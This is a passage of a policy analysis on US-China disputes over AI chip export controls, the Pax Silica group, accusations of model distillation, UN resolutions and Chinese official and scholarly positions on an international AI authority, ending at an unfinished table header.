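Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate its partners' supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its architect, the US official Jacob Helberg, justified it in a talk at the Hudson Institute by saying that opponents were using supply chains for coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash", an argument that a Chinese diplomat could also make.

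*Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of a related AI statement that they could not also join China's AI framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that each country may choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs (ChinaTechNews, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). Beijing's position was easier to defend here because it was not asking anyone to leave the American group.

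A smaller group of countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, promising to work more closely on sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The new chip rule took effect within days of the signing, and Singapore was among the five countries facing extra licence requirements, so signing the declaration evidently does not exempt a country from American controls.

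Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a staff article in a Chinese state newspaper, condemns the Pax Silica declaration as bloc politics that turns supply chains into tools of competition. The article also calls the group's principles feeble and cites a Spanish think tank's remark that the original declaration had no mechanism to carry it out. It is hard to see how such an agreement could also be a serious blockade. American licensing rules have so far restricted China far more than Pax Silica has.

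Some of the distrust is European, although the EU joined Pax Silica. France has called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

### The distillation dispute

Chip controls do not stop a company from learning from a rival's finished model. In distillation, developers put large numbers of questions to a strong model and train their own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude through 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

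Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. That defense does not address the charge about fraudulent accounts. Most of the evidence for that charge is in company records that outsiders cannot examine, and the companies would benefit from restrictions on their competitors.

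Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) that Washington considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Washington has a reason to control access to models as well as chips. Doing so would extend the Chinese complaint about technology restrictions to ordinary online services.

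### The Chinese answer at the UN and in official papers

China took its complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021, with a resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology. The text expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It urges states to drop restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, without affecting their non-proliferation duties. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions.

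China won the vote with the support of only about 40 percent of the UN's members. The United States and most of its allies voted against the resolution, arguing that existing treaties protect peaceful trade and that the resolution would undermine supplier regimes that make such trade safe. Many developing countries abstained or stayed away, although the resolution was about their access to technology.

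The resolution's legal argument is stronger for nuclear reactors than for AI chips. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise each other the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons contain similar promises. No treaty contains such a promise for AI chips, so a government that refuses to sell them may be acting unfairly, but it is not breaking the obligations the resolution refers to.

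In February 2023 the Chinese foreign ministry posted Xinhua's critique *US Hegemony and Its Perils* on its website. The chapter on technology accuses Washington of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Huawei, and says the United States has sanctioned more than 1,000 Chinese companies. Its most useful example is Japan in the 1980s, then an ally that posed no military threat. The United States threatened Japanese chipmakers with tariffs and pressed Tokyo into an agreement that favoured American firms. The chapter blames this pressure for the fall in Japan's share of the world chip market from 50 percent to 10 percent. South Korean competition and Japanese companies' own mistakes also contributed, but the American motive was openly commercial.

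The State Council Information Office returned to the subject in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper of 27 November 2025. One chapter covers both non-proliferation and the peaceful use of technology, which it treats as a right of every country. It also presents China's own export-control laws as evidence of responsible conduct. China's official position therefore accepts export controls in principle but objects to those that a few countries design for their own advantage. It is fair to judge China's use of its own controls by the same standard.

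### Is security a pretext?

The best evidence for the Chinese side comes from American officials. In September 2022, three weeks before the chip rules, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay a few generations ahead in certain technologies, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". That policy requires a rival to fall behind, whatever the rival's intentions. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which has no reason to help Beijing, likewise says the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models "for military and civilian purposes".

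The revenue deals on the H20 and H200 also support the critique. If a chip would endanger American security in Chinese hands, a 25 percent payment to the Treasury does not make it safer. Officials again gave a commercial and strategic reason, saying that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Many American supporters of the controls opposed the deals for much the same reasons.

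The American case for export controls starts from the fact that the same chips serve civilian and military users. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined Chinese military purchase records from 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. China's official policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages private companies to share technology with the armed forces. American licensing officers cannot easily establish how a chip will be used after it reaches a Chinese data centre.

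But the purchase records support both sides. They show that the Chinese military wanted American chips but bought them in small numbers, often through intermediaries. Controls on an entire industry are poorly suited to stopping orders small enough to fit in a suitcase. They make more sense if the danger comes from the most capable general models, which need many thousands of chips and which a commercial company would probably train first.

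China's commerce ministry now accepts part of that reasoning. When it proposed restricting some AI exports in October 2026, it warned that AI able to write malicious software could attack defence systems and critical infrastructure. That warning makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss fear of civilian AI as only an excuse, though they could still argue that American controls go much further than this danger requires.

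Security and economic rivalry have probably both motivated the controls, in proportions that have varied with the administration and the chip. The effect on China's development is also mixed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Science and Technology Daily cites an Associated Press report that they sped up the growth of Chinese chipmakers.

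American officials sometimes visit foreign buyers to check how they use controlled goods, and for a long time Chinese authorities delayed many of these visits. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that companies would risk being put on the Entity List if their government kept preventing checks. China's commerce ministry then began arranging visits, and in December the department removed about two dozen Chinese companies from a list of buyers it had been unable to verify. Beijing can evidently tolerate verification by foreign inspectors in Chinese companies when its own ministry arranges the visits and refusing them would mean losing trade.

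### China's own controls

China has also restricted exports to put pressure on other countries. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japanese importers reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. A 2020 export-control law allows Beijing to retaliate against countries that it believes abuse their own controls. In December 2024, one day after a new round of American chip restrictions, China banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to halt production.

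China's export rules of October 2025 borrowed the logic of the US foreign direct product rule, which Chinese officials had condemned for years as "long-arm jurisdiction". They required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if Chinese rare-earth technology had helped to produce them. Beijing would review applications connected with advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses, case by case. The rules came ten days after Washington extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies.

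China suspended the October rules for a year after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A researcher at a commerce ministry institute described that suspension as a sign of goodwill (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). If a government can suspend a security measure to show goodwill, the measure is at least partly a bargaining tool, and the same is true of the American revenue deals.

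In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, and considered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Hsiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that such limits would mirror recent American moves.

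On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed a narrower set of controls, which would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of software that generates malicious code and of the core technology in models trained on sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad. Foreigners could still use such a model online, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public.

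In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson noted that all major economies control technology exports and said that China was following international practice and not targeting any country. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of WAICO. This would reward countries for joining China's own group, though it is milder than Washington's draft threat to exclude countries that join the other side.

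| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Require licences to send advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | In force |
| US remote-access rule | Requires licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Pax Silica declarations | State shared aims on AI supply chains | Not legally binding |
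| China's April 2025 rare-earth rules | Require export licences for seven metals | In force |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Add more metals and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Stops most sales to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use goods for US military users | Stops sales to those users | In force |
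| China's 23 AI technologies | Would ban or restrict their export | Draft, but exporters must already register |

China's controls are more recent than the American ones, and several were retaliatory. Its government can also reasonably claim that it could not remain the only large economy without such tools. But given its conduct since 2023, China cannot credibly argue that export controls are in themselves a form of hegemony. It can still reasonably complain that the United States can cut it off from the most important technology of the period and that it has no say in the rules.

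### An authority that counts chips

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development for an outside body to count, because few companies can make them and large training runs need thousands. An authority that limited such runs would probably want a register of who owns the chips, and perhaps some control over who may buy more. Officials in Beijing would see this as much like the present American controls, but run by an international body.

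They would have some grounds for that view. American companies have far more advanced chips than Chinese ones, so a freeze at present levels would preserve an American lead, much as the 1963 test ban left the existing nuclear powers ahead. The chips and the machines that make them come mainly from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. If the authority punished a violation by stopping deliveries, the governments that restrict sales to China today would carry out the punishment.

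In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied that it did. Regulators later discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, even though Washington had just agreed to allow its sale. The regulators were willing to give up some computing power to avoid depending on hardware that another government might be able to monitor or switch off.

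## Official Chinese positions on governing AI, 2023–2026

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls. A day later, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing, Xi Jinping announced China's first general programme for governing AI. The timing was probably coincidental, since officials prepare such programmes over months, but several sentences in the programme describe the American controls quite closely.

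### The 2023 initiative and the 2024 UN resolution

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the programme in English as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", repeating China's old complaint about COCOM and its successors. It also objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which fairly describes how Beijing sees the US Entity List and chip export rules.

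Other phrases come from older disputes. The ministry wants all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", much as Beijing argued in the 1960s against a nuclear order with two classes of state. Its call for more "representation and voice" for developing countries uses the language of IMF reform. The ministry also asks companies that sell AI abroad to obey local laws, and opposes the use of AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems", as the doctrine of cyber sovereignty would require.

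China ends the initiative by supporting UN discussions "to establish an international institution to govern AI". Supporting discussions commits China to little, and the ministry also wants "a gradual approach" and decisions by consensus, which would let any member, including the United States, block a rule. The initiative favours AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not specify who would review them. China's Mission to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General within a week, in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

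Neither the 2025 action plan nor the AI passages of the 2026 white paper repeat the phrase about an institution to govern AI. Chinese officials choose such wording carefully, so Beijing may have become less interested in the idea. It may also expect WAICO, which it proposed in July 2025, to do some of the work of such an institution.

China's first AI resolution at the UN, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, was much milder. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. It covers only non-military AI and mostly encourages richer countries to provide training, finance and joint laboratories. Its call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" reflects the older grievance. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, used the occasion to attack a planned American rule against investment in Chinese AI and chips,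 according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

The United States could support China's 2024 resolution because it created no duty to sell anything. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier can refuse. In 2021 China had asked the General Assembly to criticise export restrictions more openly, and 53 states voted against it. The 2024 resolution won over those opponents by dropping most of the criticism. It also refers repeatedly to human rights, a term absent from both the 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan, so China will accept that language when it wants a consensus. In March 2024, while under American chip controls, China had joined the consensus on an American-led resolution, as Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out.

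### The two programmes of 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented China's next programme in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American plan lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a policy action.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) contains almost no grievances. It asks governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but does not repeat China's 2023 complaints about monopolies, coercive measures and exclusive groups. China was probably trying to recruit partners, many of which also want good relations with Washington. The plan makes the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and assigns technical standards to the ITU, ISO and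 IEC, where China already has an equal vote and a growing number of posts.

Two details of the plan matter for an AI authority. One is a proposal for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries would accept each other's test results. This is the closest the plan comes to common checks, and each country would still do its own testing. The other is a promise of an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. Each government would presumably decide what is sensitive, the same discretion the US government claims over chips.

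China repeated these grievances in September 2025 in its Global Governance Initiative. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' concept paper finds three faults in existing institutions: they underrepresent developing countries, they have lost authority (partly because of unilateral sanctions), and they are not effective enough. It cites the lack of rules for AI, cyberspace and outer space as examples of the third fault. The paper then includes AI in a short list of priorities that begins with reform of the international financial system, which makes AI rules part of the same programme as votes at the IMF.

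Later that month, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu applied the initiative's five principles to AI one at a time in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). Under sovereign equality, he argued that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". Under the rule of law, he warned against "overstretching of the national security concept", the standard Chinese charge against export controls, and called for preventing AI "from becoming an instrument of hegemony".

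### The white paper of June 2026

China's State Council Information Office published its white paper on global governance on 17 June 2026, the last day of a G7 summit in France. The white paper accuses "a certain major power" of withdrawing from international organizations and agreements, cutting funds to key bodies, blocking Security Council resolutions and paralysing the WTO's system for settling disputes. It blames "some countries" for the delays to IMF and World Bank reform and for trade and technology wars. The plural is accurate, since several European states would also lose IMF votes in a realignment, and Japan and the Netherlands joined the US chip controls.

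Near the end, the document claims that "exclusive governing clubs" are losing their foundation. It names none, though its publication date makes the G7 an obvious candidate. It also condemns "small yards with high walls", a play on the Biden administration's description of its technology controls as a small yard with a high fence.

Yet the white paper sees no need for the present system to be "dismantled and rebuilt in full" or "replaced entirely". "In full" and "entirely" leave room for partial replacement, and for new bodies where none exists. The white paper counts AI among the gaps in governance, so China can found an AI organization without contradicting the document.

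The white paper contains little about AI. It lists the misuse of AI among new security risks and says governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics". The longest passage on AI, in a chapter on public goods between climate policy and public health, lists what China has offered other countries, including training workshops, a "Digital South" project and the proposal for WAICO. On military AI, the white paper calls for weapon systems to "remain under human control at all times" and for governments to prevent an arms race. Its AI passages neither endorse nor reject licences for large models, inspections of data centres or limits on training.

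At the press conference, Zhou Haibing of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, responded to a question on AI governance by rejecting "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). In July, the agency and other departments issued an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Much of the Chinese government evidently treats international AI policy as a matter of development and markets as much as safety.

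### Summits, military declarations and UN votes

Readers can partly check these texts against China's conduct in international forums. Those forums include a series of government summits on AI that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and a separate series on military AI that began in The Hague.

| Forum | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed it |
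| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| AI summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Attended but did not sign the ministers' statement | Signed |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse the blueprint | Endorsed it |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Refused |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
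| UN vote on the scientific panel's members, February 2026 | In favour | Against |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

CSIS describes China's line as broadly consistent from Bletchley to Paris, but its account leaves out Seoul. China has been more cautious about military AI than civilian AI. It endorsed the general 2023 text but none of the more detailed later ones. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has supported a ban only on a narrow class, such as weapons that nobody can stop after launch. The white paper's demand for human control "at all times" is therefore much broader than the ban China has backed.

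The American position has changed more. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration and led the UN resolution of March 2024. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, then signed a vaguer one in New Delhi, as Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports. Before that signing, the head of the American delegation told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." So a signature on a summit statement is poor evidence that either government would accept an authority with real powers.

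The Chinese and American governments have diverged at the UN over how to govern AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created by consensus a panel of forty scientists and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). A month later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No American delegation attended the launch of the dialogue the next day.

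In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Newsday reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China. A large majority could therefore create a body to study AI over American objections, but could not license American companies over them. Similarly, the 89 governments that signed the 2012 telecommunications rules in Dubai could not change how the internet ran.

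The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke about capacity-building. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting. Most other groups, including companies and campaigners, put safety first. China's emphasis on development is therefore close to what most governments want, but not to what most other participants want. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that session.

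### Why Washington refuses

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) is the fullest statement of the American case. Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps poor countries out of the AI economy, that fear could do to AI what it did to nuclear power, and that central control would increase the danger of tyranny. CSIS adds another reason, the AI Action Plan's warning that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over international efforts to govern AI.

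Kratsios offered American technology instead of common rules, along with loans, a fund at the World Bank and Peace Corps volunteers to help install it. He and Jia defined sovereignty in ways that suit their own countries' exporters. Kratsios said a country would gain "real AI sovereignty" by owning and using the best available systems. Jia said in Geneva that digital sovereignty is the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

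The United States also appeals to sovereignty in rejecting UN control of AI. It told the UN's disarmament committee that such control would be "counterproductive" and that "AI governance must respect national sovereignty".

American officials have a practical reason to worry about UN rules. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the scientific panel's first report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Limits on the largest systems would therefore fall mainly on American companies, while nearly all the governments voting on them would have little to lose. But the American objection to central control is hard to reconcile with American export controls, which let officials in Washington decide which companies may buy advanced chips abroad. Governments with no vote in those decisions may reasonably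 prefer rules they could help write.

### Equality and the veto

China's defence of sovereign equality is weakest at the Security Council, where it can veto any substantive resolution. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council in September 2025 that it was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed the debate and found that other states disagree about whether the Council should have such a role. If an AI authority referred violations to the Council, as the IAEA can with nuclear violations, either China or the United States could veto any penalty against itself or a partner.

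China's official response is that the UN Security Council needs more members from the developing world. *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative* (Wang Yi, 2025) calls for reform that gives small and medium-sized countries a voice. The white paper adds that Africa has suffered a historical injustice and deserves "special arrangements". Neither text proposes limiting the veto. China also opposed a 2005 plan for new permanent seats, which would have included Japan and India. The white paper criticises Washington for blocking Council resolutions, but China has also used its veto, for instance alongside Russia over Syria.

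Chinese diplomats could better defend the veto by arguing that the UN Charter establishes it alongside sovereign equality, and that the great powers would probably not have joined or stayed without it. That is a good argument, but it closely resembles the American case for weighted voting at the IMF, where large contributors also want protection before they commit themselves. Beijing can't consistently accept this reasoning at the UN and call weighted voting at the IMF hegemony. China would therefore probably tolerate special rights for leading AI powers in a global AI authority if it held them as well.

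### The charge of state control

Basu, a researcher on technology and sovereignty at Leiden University, argues that Beijing wants international AI rules that entrench state control, and that it supports the UN as "a body that it increasingly believes it can control". Chinese language models might also carry censorship into any country that uses them. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, likewise argues that Beijing uses talk of strengthening existing institutions to hide a larger strategic aim.

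There is good evidence for part of this. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the 2023 initiative protects each state's "social order" from outside interference. But the UN's AI bodies so far show little sign of Chinese control. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the scientific panel, and one of the four themes in Geneva covered human rights. Basu says the 2024 resolution links AI to national sovereignty, but the word "sovereignty" does not appear in it.

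Chinese officials reply that they impose no system on anyone, that every country may choose its own path, and that foreign suppliers must obey its laws. Wang Yi counters by blaming the paralysis of international bodies on countries that leave them or stop funding them. The argument that each country may choose its own path answers the charge that China forces its model on other governments, but it does not help a citizen whose own government wants to use AI for censorship, because sovereign equality protects states only from each other.

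### Why some developing countries agree

Many governments that share China's complaints have reasons of their own. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) transcribes a September 2025 Security Council debate in which Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. The minister argued that Africa had missed earlier technological revolutions because of colonial rule, and said the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for this one. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the power of the few countries and companies that develop most AI.

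China belongs to that small group of countries, so agreeing with its critique does not mean supporting its leadership. Some governments want more than Beijing has proposed. In the same debate, Panama asked for an international regulatory framework and independent audits of AI systems. It then joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in June 2026.

Funding is another reason to listen to China, but also a reason to doubt what it offers. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls for commitments with financing and measurable progress. The white paper offers projects and training but, as Chatham House observed, no major new funds.

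In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing the institutions Beijing proposed. Two months later 29 countries signed the treaty to establish WAICO. This was a real gain for Beijing, but far more governments, 117, had voted for the UN's scientific panel.

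## What Chinese scholars and advisers say about an international AI body, 2023–2026

Chinese scholars and retired officials have been more specific than their government about what an AI authority might do. Some see American leadership in AI as the newest form of hegemony and want China to build alternatives to it. Others, including several government advisers, have signed proposals for an international body with registration, audits and penalties.

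### Closed models and open ones

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. It cited the danger of misuse and gave access only to selected users, including the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li Yan, 2026) called this an "exclusive AI club" that shut most countries out to preserve a technological lead. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts usually link to the Ministry of State Security.

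The complaint has a practical basis, because only a government with such a model can look for weaknesses in its own power grid and in everyone else's. But Li also describes Mythos as powerful enough to break into banks, energy networks and defence systems, which is a good reason not to release it to everyone. China's commerce ministry made a similar judgment six months later, when it proposed an export ban on software that generates malicious code. Li recommends independent Chinese technology and "multilateral coordination", but proposes no institution and does not say who should decide which governments get access.

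Cai Cuihong, the Fudan professor whose Qiushi article attacked American digital hegemony, expects further American pressure to backfire. In a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai, who is deputy director of a Fudan centre on AI governance, argued that restrictions on Chinese models would change how Chinese companies compete. Instead of trying to catch up with closed American models, as Cai says they do now, they would compete through a worldwide network of open-source models that anyone can download and adapt.

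Cai does not promise that this would succeed. Costs would probably rise first, then Chinese substitutes would appear, and a leap in ability might come only much later. If companies merely duplicate each other's work, the pressure could make the gap permanent. The prediction also matters for any AI authority, because a regulator can order a company to stop selling access to a closed model but cannot recall an open one from thousands of private computers. As the world relies more on open models, an authority would have to do more before they are released.

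Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing often exchanges views with officials at the foreign ministry, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. In *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay, Di compares spreading China's models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Under this approach, China would use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to win developing countries first, with a "land-grabbing" mentality and "even at a loss if necessary".

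Western critics suspect that Chinese capacity-building is meant to create dependence, and Di's essay supports that suspicion. Other Chinese scholars reject that aim. Cai says China should not replace dependence on the United States with dependence on itself. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu et al., 2026), a report from the same Fudan centre, likewise calls for developing countries to have their own computing facilities, language models and safety tests.

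Di also doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive, and describes the hope for it as a comfort to American companies facing Chinese competition. Someone who holds this view has little reason to accept limits on training, since the limits would guard against an event they don't expect. Di wrote seven months before Anthropic disclosed Mythos, which made the dangers of advanced models harder to dismiss.

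### Common standards with little central power

Jia Zifang teaches at China Foreign Affairs University, which belongs to the foreign ministry, and Wang Dong teaches at Peking University. In *Governing AI before it governs us* (2026), they propose starting with technical safety standards, "the lowest common denominator among states". Their model is civil aviation, where governments with very different politics follow the same safety rules. National technology authorities, police agencies and leading companies would write the standards together. Two possible rules are a ban on letting AI systems make wartime decisions independently and common labels for AI-generated images and video.

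Jia and Wang would also let AI systems help spot risks and draft rules, while humans set the aims and make the decisions. They say that slowing innovation is not the solution. Their scheme could therefore include an aviation-style standards body, but hardly one that could refuse permission for a training run.

Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, would divide AI governance among three groups. Governments would set binding legal minimums, companies would build them into their products, and international organizations would align standards and help countries recognize each other's certificates. *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), a United Nations University account of a speech by Ji, gives his reason for this modest international role. He argues that moral values differ too much between civilizations for one ethical code, so countries should agree on whether a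 system is predictable, auditable and controllable.

An international body that tested only for control would be easier to agree on than a common ethics, and it would suit Beijing because it would have no reason to examine censorship. But procedure alone would not be enough, because someone must still set the limits before an auditor can check whether a chatbot stays within them.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has more direct access to government than most of these scholars. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. On 30 April 2026 Xue spoke at a panel on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. According to the transcript in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue called existing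 international efforts fragmented and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of technological change and rivalry between the main AI powers. Xue said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe" and proposed that the United States and China develop safety standards, safety technology and emergency procedures together.

Three months later Xue gave an interview to People's Daily, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. Xue told this domestic audience that there was little reason to expect more from the United States, and praised China's leadership. Xue also described a division of labour between the UN, which has legitimacy because nearly every state belongs to it, and WAICO, which would turn the UN's ideas into practical projects. Xue said a state that ignored a UN measure would face moral condemnation, but neither organization would impose a stronger penalty. Xue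 still insisted that people must keep ultimate control of AI and that the world must avoid a stage at which systems improve themselves without human engineers. Xue mentioned growing calls for a pause in development but neither backed nor rejected one.

Two Chinese university centres disagree about how well the UN is doing on AI governance. In July 2026 Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan described a system gradually forming around the UN, and contrasted it with a "closed rule system" that a few countries would define. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance, had been much harsher eight months earlier. Its *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025) warned that the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue would have limited influence without decision-making power and ways to enforce decisions. It also criticised a flood of non-binding statements for creating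 "an illusion of action". This comes close to arguing for an authority, but the institute recommends only adaptable rules, cooperation in selected areas, a larger role for non-governmental groups and better measurement.

Xiao Qian, the institute's vice-dean, asks for even less in *Beyond the AI race* (2026). Xiao wants the two powers to discuss safety standards, risk evaluation, crisis communication and ways to build confidence, with the UN in the central role.

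### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most detailed proposals with Chinese signatories come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has signed all five IDAIS statements. Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

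IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists signatories from Chinese industry, including the head of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, who both signed in Beijing. Two experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai.

| Meeting | What developers and governments would do | What would happen internationally |
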